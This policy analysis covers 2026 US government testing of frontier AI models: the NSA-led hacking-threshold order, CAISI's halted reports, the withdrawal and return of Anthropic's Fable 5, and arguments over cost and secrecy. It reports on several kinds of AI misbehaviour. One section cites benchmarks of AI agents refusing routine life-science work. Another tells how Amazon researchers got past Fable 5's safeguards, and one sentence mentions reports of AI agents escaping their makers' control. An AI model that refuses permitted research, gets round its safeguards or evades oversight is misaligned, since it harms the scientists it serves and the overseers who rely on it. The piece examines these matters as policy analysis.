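Executive Order 14409 grew out of a warning from Anthropic, which announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. UK AISI's tests then confirmed an unusually large jump in capability. Officials had the finding and policy changed, roughly as supporters of the early-warning argument describe.

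The White House order directs NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. If NSA's director judges that a model crosses the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls under the voluntary 30-day access scheme. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for 90 days. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they may choose not to share any.

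For hacking, the order also has officials and the developer choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that companies running power grids or banks can strengthen their defenses before attackers have the same tool. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order never mentions biology or nuclear weapons. It has no similar program for biological threats, which might brief DNA suppliers and vaccine developers on what a coming model can do. It also gives no named role to the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, which have most of the relevant experts.

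Even for hacking, officials did not finish the testing framework until August 1, three to four months after Anthropic's announcement. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months, so the government may have used up most of its lead time deciding how to test the next such model. However, the order gave agencies only 30 days to start strengthening their own networks.

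In a neutral summary for Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Developers cannot decline every part of the scheme, however, because the NSA can assess a model without their agreement. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

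NSA also helps write the standard it applies. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warned that officials might delay a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and that nobody outside the agencies could catch the mistake. The memo proposed that federally funded research centers, which already do secret work and do not depend on AI companies for money, run the tests and report to NSA, whose director would still make the decision. This would add a second opinion while keeping the test questions secret. Tests for biological weapons risk could use the same arrangement, but the memo's proposals, like the order, concern hacking.

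### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

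The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Biology rarely comes up in the year's record, and here it appears as a reason to publish less. No known test result prompted the halt.

CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so officials who already received its findings may have lost no information. The halt in publication affected everyone else who might need to prepare, such as hospitals and DNA suppliers. They lost little information about biology, because CAISI had published almost nothing on the subject since 2024.

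The halt was partial at first. In July CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and later that month it published the joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Both models are Chinese. Officials may have wanted to protect information about American models while still publicizing the weaknesses of foreign ones, but they have not said so. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

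### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards, and gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. US government testers and UK AISI had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. No tester had found a method that broadly defeated them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

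According to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on Friday, June 12, that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

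CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it described as the outcome of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. One participant, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concern, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

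Amazon reported that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them, but the case for withdrawing the model depended on uplift, meaning how much it added to what attackers could already do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models that the company tested on the same tasks could produce the same demonstration, including older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with a weaker model that was still available.

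Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the events, told Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted. The government released little about what had alarmed it, so outsiders cannot check whether it had other evidence.

Ramkumar also said that officials feared someone could get around safeguards meant to prevent "cyberattacks, bioweapons, and other bad things". The worry was reasonable because a weakness in one kind of safeguard may extend to another. But according to Anthropic, the report concerned only software, and nobody has published evidence that the biology safeguards failed.

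CAISI had a clearer role in ending the withdrawal. Its researchers tested the old safeguards and an improved version and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let a set of American organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is the best public example of a CAISI finding contributing to a decision, although the decision was to let a model back onto the market.

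Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. This criticism of the process is fair, but people will keep finding weaknesses after a model's release, and a government that could act only on its own scheduled tests would have to ignore them. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts.

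The episode weakens the objection that nobody has the authority to act, because export control law was enough to stop an American company's closed model. The same law would not have worked on an open-weight model.

The settlement may matter more for biology than the withdrawal did. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and its threat intelligence reports before publication. If it shared the reports as promised, some officials read about the scientists it had blocked from virus and toxin research before the public could on September 10. What they did with the information is not public.

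### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI told the government about GPT-5.6's capabilities before the planned launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. It launched the model publicly on July 9, after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The June order expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

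In this case the government acted before the public release, as supporters of early warning want. The delay also added 13 days to prepare in case the model's safeguards failed at launch.

Officials have not published what they found or feared. The model had set records in SecureBio's pre-release biology tests, but there is no public sign that this finding affected the 13-day delay or that anyone used the time to strengthen biological defenses.

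### A framework that only participants can read

On August 4, three days after finishing the testing framework, White House staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order does not require publication.

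*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers tests of hacking ability. It leaves out open models. A policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because a scheme built on cooperation with developers cannot bind Chinese ones. This limit is realistic, but the government's main testing scheme therefore excludes the models that are hardest to control after release.

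NSA has the central role. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If NSA got that access, it could in principle pass models to agencies with expertise in biology or nuclear weapons. The order neither requires nor forbids this, and NSA has not announced any plan to do it.

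In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the government was using. It sued on September 1, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

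### The argument over secrecy

The administration has defended the secrecy only briefly. It has argued that parts of the evaluation need protection, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The June order classifies the tests and requires officials to protect developers' intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the whole effort as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep America's lead in AI.

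There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign spies could use detailed results to identify the model most worth stealing. The case for secrecy is even stronger in biology, because engineers can often repair a software flaw soon after learning of it, but there is no similar fix to protect people from a pathogen that a test result had pointed to.

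Critics mostly want the White House to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Protect Democracy asked the court to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records, such as the terms of participation and the rules on who gets early access. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". A coalition from the left and the right also wanted the framework published. Smaller developers had reason to agree, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

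The critics also fear favoritism. The Center for American Progress pointed out that an administration could secretly give early access to its political allies, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. The public has no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

Their reply is convincing about the rules but much less so about the tests. An evaluator can publish scores while withholding the questions, as UK AISI already does for biology. Secrecy about the rules also hampers early warning. A DNA supplier or a foreign health ministry cannot plan for a model crossing the American threshold without knowing what the threshold covers or whether anyone would tell them.

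### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. He accepted the NSA's role in testing but asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He emphasized CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which had helped American developers avoid insecure ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

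On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to explain the changes of director, the deleted web page and the halt to the reports. In his letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he also complained that CAISI's newest assessments no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship. CAISI and UK AISI had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and Khanna asked what the department would do in response. That finding was public, but it is unclear whether it changed any decision.

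Neither letter mentions biological or nuclear weapons. Even the members of Congress trying to protect CAISI's work wrote mainly about competition with China and hacking. In November CAISI still had no permanent director and had not resumed its reports, so the letters had little visible effect.

Congress could strengthen CAISI by writing its duties into law. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or the leading companies is legally required to listen to it. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would make the center permanent and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which includes NNSA. That could make it easier to combine unclassified biology tests with classified nuclear ones. It would also take the center out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth.

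### The September accord and CAISI's independence

After a summer of reports about AI agents escaping their makers' control, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leading companies on September 29 and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but it is too early to know whether they will cover biological or nuclear risk. Auditors hired by a company also have more reason to soften bad news than government testers do.

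The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics worried that political staff might alter or mute findings on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

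CAISI had tested Fable 5 in June, but others made the decision. A direct channel to the White House might have given CAISI's results more weight, but it would also make it easier for political staff to suppress a result that embarrassed an American company. Because CAISI no longer publishes reports, outsiders could not tell whether the White House had suppressed a finding or CAISI had never made one.

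### How the British institute compares

UK AISI cannot stop a release either. Its influence comes from being useful to companies and close to ministers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI has several times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff.

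A finding of this kind can lead to a fix without any legal power, because testers can tell the developer about a weakness before launch. System cards are an imperfect measure of how often this happens, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may pass on its findings in secret. Anthropic credited CAISI with checking its repaired safeguards in June, but only the British institute has a public record of routinely finding weaknesses before release.

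UK AISI contributes to British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends the country against hacking. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. UK AISI can therefore take its findings fairly directly to the people who could act on them. CAISI, by contrast, had to compete for attention with many other officials and business leaders who were giving advice.

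However, Britain's early warning depends on American permission. The June 12 directive barred all foreign nationals, which, as written, included UK AISI's testers. Axios asked in August whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners under the new framework but could not get an answer, and the British government did not respond to its questions. If the US government withheld the newest models from Britain, UK AISI would have to wait for their public release.

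UK AISI has close ties to ministers, but there appears to be no published case in which its biology results led them to change DNA screening, vaccine stocks or public health plans. Its private briefings may have prompted unannounced precautions.

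## The case that the costs outweigh the benefits

Testing uses public money and may delay the release of models, even when nobody acts on the results. Scientists can also lose access to tools that someone has judged too dangerous. Critics from the libertarian right to the liberal left think these burdens outweigh the benefits. Most object less to the tests than to the power over AI companies that they expect governments to gain through testing.

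### What the critics argue

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most thorough case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting the number of actors who have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper. Controls would therefore have to keep tightening, and a defense that relies on a single barrier fails completely if that barrier is breached. They prefer resilience, making society better able to withstand harm from any source.

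*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because a bomb needs scarce material. AI has no such bottleneck, so the essay predicts that restrictions would gain a few months at most. To gain that time, governments restrict people because of harm that has not happened, put the burden on toolmakers instead of attackers, and often bypass the legislature. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software in this way and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

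In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) doubts that a government could certify a model as safe. Lyons argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a model's behavior depends on a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses, and even its developer cannot predict every failure. Lyons also argues that companies have good reasons to police themselves. Without a government order, Anthropic discovered Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests and gave selected companies early access to the model so they could strengthen their defenses. Lyons adds that lawsuits would punish companies that were less careful. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Encode, said American technology regulation has traditionally responded to harm after it happens.

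Another objection, specific to weapons, is that assessments of AI underrate both hands-on skill and the difficulty of combining many stages of work into a working program, as *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues.

Together these arguments make a serious case that monitoring does more harm than good. Most tests measure the part of weapons work that may matter least. The results give governments a few months' warning, but none has visibly used that time to prepare for a biological threat. The state also gains power over AI companies, biologists lose useful tools, and officials neglect defenses that would also work against natural epidemics.

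### Public money

The testers' budgets are small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total to about $15 million a year. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027.

IFP estimated that a minimal center, able to run basic tests and set baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Doing everything the AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI would cost $84 million. Of that, $24.6 million would pay for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and following the field, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing in experts. The remaining $32 million would cover computing, contractors and support staff.

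Sources differ on how much less funding CAISI gets than its British counterpart, UK AISI. ABC News reported that CAISI gets about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reported that UK AISI gets almost six times CAISI's funding. The first ratio is based only on CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while the second also includes the loan. Both imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

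IFP also calculated that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That looks too high, because federal spending is roughly four times the British government's. The same share would be nearer $350 million, unless IFP used a higher figure for Britain's spending.

Few critics complain about sums of this size. IFP compared its $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The figure excludes spending by NNSA and NSA on classified tests and by companies on helping the testers, but even several times as much would be a small part of the federal budget. A House rule is a bigger obstacle than any objection to the cost, because it kept lawmakers from raising CAISI's funding above $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act. A draft of another bill, however, would authorize $100 million.

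### Delayed releases

Delayed releases could do far more harm. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that under the June order, the public may wait longer than the 30 days of government review, because trusted partners usually get the model first. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

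Reviews can also overlap. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had needed a 90-day review, as an early draft of the order reportedly proposed, the testers would have been working on about six models at any time. With 30-day reviews, they would have had about two.

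The known delays in 2026 were shorter, with the public waiting 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 days for Fable 5 to return. Nobody has publicly linked either wait to a biological test, and there appears to be no published estimate of what the delays cost. Users still had the previous models, so the direct loss was only the difference between the old and new models for a few weeks. The loss grows if customers switch permanently to a competitor, or if the delay holds up every later model too.

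Careful design can limit the delay from testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that would require a CAISI evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would often miss the deadline, however, and the requirement would then have little effect. Tests need not delay a release if they run during the company's own final checks, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 did.

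### Voluntary testing that becomes a license

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the current US system is worse than an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which Londoño also opposes. After the government had Fable 5 withdrawn and GPT-5.6 held back, Londoño wrote, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño argues that a formal regulator would have to base its decisions on specific risks, publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within the powers Congress gave it, whereas the White House can call its tests voluntary and retaliate against companies that do not cooperate.

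Others with very different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program "de facto involuntary licensing", and the Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion from the left. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics thought the June order sensible overall, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that it could turn into gatekeeping that favors established companies. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

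The critics are right about what happened in June, but it is weak evidence against testing because, as Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out, no systematic evaluation led to the withdrawal of Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rank voluntary pre-deployment evaluations as a relatively mild measure, and they think such tests, done well, could give defenders more time.

Good testing might even make licensing less likely. Another Lawfare article argues that officials overreach when a new capability surprises them. After Mythos, for example, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for FDA-style approval. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the "almost vibes-based system" of approvals on a failure to prepare and hire experts, PYMNTS reported. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner described CAISI as an "early alert system" that could make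 licenses unnecessary. This is plausible, but an expert agency can calm officials only if they listen to it, and CAISI had little influence in June.

The critics' alternative, punishing companies after harm occurs, would work poorly for biological weapons. An epidemic could do more damage than most AI developers could pay for, and a court would struggle to establish whether any model had helped the attacker, and if so, which one.

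### Political misuse

A government that can hold back a model can use that power for purposes other than safety. Londoño expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the danger is especially great for AI because its products generate speech. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly require changes to a model's output before allowing its release. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the June order followed the public fight over military use of Claude. Observers had reason to wonder whether the government would use model reviews to improve safety or to punish a disobedient company.

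A secret finding about a pathogen would give officials an effective pretext for acting against an AI company, because the company could not rebut the finding in public and few journalists could check it. No published evidence shows officials using a biological test this way.

Supporters of stronger oversight mostly accept this criticism and propose legal limits. Third Way favors mandatory vetting but wants each decision to be based on evidence about the model, since decisions based on relationships look political even when they are not. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Courts can examine classified evidence in private, so these protections could cover biology too. They would also cost little and would not slow the tests.

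### Biologists refused help

The best-measured harm is to scientists, whose routine work AI agents sometimes refuse to do. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published life-science research, including one that resembled work on antivenom. The agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of attempts, depending on which of 16 combinations of model and software was used. Most refusals came from filters that companies run alongside their models. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 percent of the tasks, while the model itself declined 4 percent. The researchers did not consider every refusal a mistake, because some of the tasks were dual-use. But scientific journals had already published the methods, so the refusals applied a stricter standard than the journals did.

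Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found an even wider spread in refusal rates when they tested 19 models in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, grouped in sets of three. Each set posed the same task for proteins of increasing sensitivity, starting with an ordinary human protein. One model refused 0.1 percent of the requests and another refused 94.6 percent.

Refusals do the most damage in long automated projects, where a single refusal can stop the whole project. If an agent had an independent 3 percent chance of refusing each step, it would finish about 40 percent of 30-step projects.

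A filter meant to catch dangerous biology questions can also catch many harmless ones. Anthropic's original filter for Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut these transfers by about 85 percent, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Most of the questions originally transferred were therefore probably harmless, such as what a laboratory result meant. Even after the change, Anthropic wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Research that leads to useful medicine can resemble dangerous work. The blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

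It is less clear that government testing causes these refusals. All 19 models in the protein study were available at the same time, and Weidener and colleagues found that how often a model refused depended on which company developed it, but that the company's country did not predict refusals. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. That points to company policy as the main cause, though officials can influence that policy, and the US threat assessment did influence the safeguards Anthropic set for Fable 5. Anthropic also said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so blocking broadly allowed an earlier release.

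Better-targeted safeguards could hinder legitimate research less. *BioTIER* (2026) criticizes developers both for refusing whole areas of biology and for letting through too much, and offers a test for more selective refusals. Anthropic now has a verification program that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. A student or a small institute in a poor country may struggle to prove who they are, so verification helps them less than it helps an established laboratory.

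Nobody appears to have estimated how much research the refusals have prevented. A biologist whose request one model refuses can often use another, and so can a misuser, which limits both the loss to science and the protection the refusals provide.

### Hazardous knowledge in one place

Testing itself creates dangerous material. A realistic biological test needs questions, correct answers and a record of where each model helped most. Testers may also hold versions of a model without its safeguards. A thief or a disloyal employee could take all of this from one office, whereas the knowledge is otherwise scattered among many specialists. For this reason, Wintermute and colleagues published only two of their 107 test items and restricted access to the rest.

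There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing biological test questions from a government. Companies and nonprofits also write such tests, so closing the government's program would not remove the danger. A single well-guarded collection could be safer than a dozen poorly guarded ones, though a theft from it would be worse. IFP expects CAISI to develop its weapons tests with the Department of Homeland Security and the Energy Department, which has guarded weapons secrets for decades. Testers can reduce the risk further by using harmless substitute tasks where these are good enough and by deleting a company's model when they finish.

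### False reassurance

Lyons warns that government certification would provide "at most a false sense of security". Ho and Berg found weaknesses in biology tests that support this warning.

An imperfect test can do net harm if people take fewer precautions when a model passes. In an example with invented numbers, 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and tests catch eight of the 10. Ordinary precautions, such as screening DNA orders, cut the harm from a dangerous model by half, and special precautions after a warning cut it by nine-tenths. In the table, one unit of harm is what one dangerous model would do with no precautions.

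| Situation | Harm from the eight caught | Harm from the two missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, ordinary precautions for every model | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tests, but nobody acts on warnings and people relax about models that pass | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Tests, someone acts on warnings, and people relax about models that pass | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Tests, someone acts on warnings, and ordinary precautions stay in place | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

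In the second row, testing is worse than not testing, even though the tests are right about most models. To avoid this, officials need to keep the ordinary precautions and act on the tests' warnings. Testers can help by reporting what they examined and what they left out, as UK AISI does, instead of calling a model safe. The danger is greatest when a company or a minister repeats a result without those details.

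### DNA screening and other general defenses

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should put most of their effort into stopping the later steps of a biological attack, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend screening DNA orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* adds wastewater monitoring, faster diagnosis of unknown infections and more capacity to make vaccines. It also points out that US screening rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every private DNA supplier.

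DNA screening and outbreak detection have a clear advantage over testing AI models. A test result applies to one model and soon goes out of date, while DNA screening works regardless of what help a misuser has had. Outbreak detection also works against natural epidemics. Screening cannot stop someone who already has legitimate access to a pathogen, but if a government could fund only screening or testing, the case for screening would be stronger.

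Governments can easily afford both model testing and general defenses, however. CAISI's $15 million would pay for very little of a national monitoring network, and closing the center would not make a DNA screening law more likely. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain, the obstacle is that general defenses need many agencies, legislators and businesses to work together, which Washington does badly, whereas a president can act alone against a few AI companies. Political attention is scarcer than money. Testing may increase that attention by giving officials a reason to act, or reduce it by letting them feel that they have already dealt with the problem.

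Early warning also helps defenders know when to hurry, and the most prominent critics of AI restrictions do not oppose it. Toner agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot stop capabilities from spreading, but describes the time before they spread as an "adaptation buffer" for building defenses. The early release of Mythos Preview gave some companies and agencies such a buffer, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice. Narayanan and Kapoor also include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government among the policies they think would help however AI develops.

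### A break-even estimate

A rough calculation shows which costs matter most. Testing is worth its cost in a given year if

a × c × L > B + D.

Here L is the loss from an epidemic, B is the testers' budget, and D is the cost of delayed releases. The yearly probability of an epidemic would fall by c if someone always acted on the testers' warnings, and a is the share of warnings that someone acts on.

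This calculation assumes that an epidemic kills 100,000 people and values the loss at $1 trillion, or $10 million per life. That is roughly the value US agencies use when they assess safety rules, and it leaves out economic damage. The calculation also assumes that every benefit of testing comes from preventing such epidemics, which is unfair to CAISI because its budget also pays for work on hacking and other subjects. The delay costs in the table are assumptions too, because nobody has measured them.

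| Testers' budget | Cost of delay | Cut needed if someone always acts | Cut needed if someone acts one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | None | 0.0015 points | 0.015 points |
| $84 million | None | 0.0084 points | 0.084 points |
| $84 million | $500 million | 0.058 points | 0.58 points |
| $15 million | $5 billion | 0.502 points | 5.0 points |
| $84 million | $5 billion | 0.508 points | 5.1 points |

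The experts surveyed in 2025 expected protected proprietary models and mandatory DNA screening together to cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points in their influenza scenario. If delay costs nothing and officials act on every warning, an $84 million program would pay for itself with a hundredth of that effect. If delay costs $5 billion, the program would need three-fifths of that effect, which is implausible for testing alone. If officials also ignore nine warnings in ten, it would need six times that effect.

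The maximum benefit is smaller under the forecasters' estimate of the present risk, 0.3 percent a year. Eliminating that risk entirely would be worth $3 billion, so on these assumptions reviews that cost $5 billion could not pay for themselves, however good the tests were.

But 100,000 deaths is the minimum for the epidemics the forecasters considered. GovAI's scenario implied about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which would raise the loss to $14 trillion. The program with $5 billion in delay would then need to cut the risk by only 0.036 percentage points, about an eighth of its present level, to justify its cost. Someone who accepts that death toll could reasonably support even expensive reviews. Someone who agrees with the quarter of forecasters who put the risk at 0.005 percent or less would reject even the $84 million program at 100,000 deaths, because eliminating the risk entirely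 would not justify the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to any calculation of this kind. They argue that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to derive them from. They add that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restrictions or the violation of people's freedom. A break-even estimate avoids part of the problem, since it measures how large an effect testing would need to break even, rather than how likely an epidemic is. But someone still has to judge whether testing could have that effect, and the table leaves out lost freedom and the research that refusals prevent.

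The estimate is more useful for comparing the costs with one another. If delay costs $5 billion, raising the budget from $15 million to $84 million hardly changes the required cut, while removing the delay reduces it about sixtyfold. The $5 billion figure assumes that ten models a year each wait 30 days, at about $17 million per day. The extra $69 million for testers would pay for itself if it shortened those waits by 1.4 percent, even without preventing any harm.

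Acting on warnings matters almost as much as avoiding delay. If a prior agreement with DNA suppliers and health agencies raised the share of warnings that lead to action from 10% to 50%, the required cut would fall by 80%. The June order made such arrangements only for hacking.
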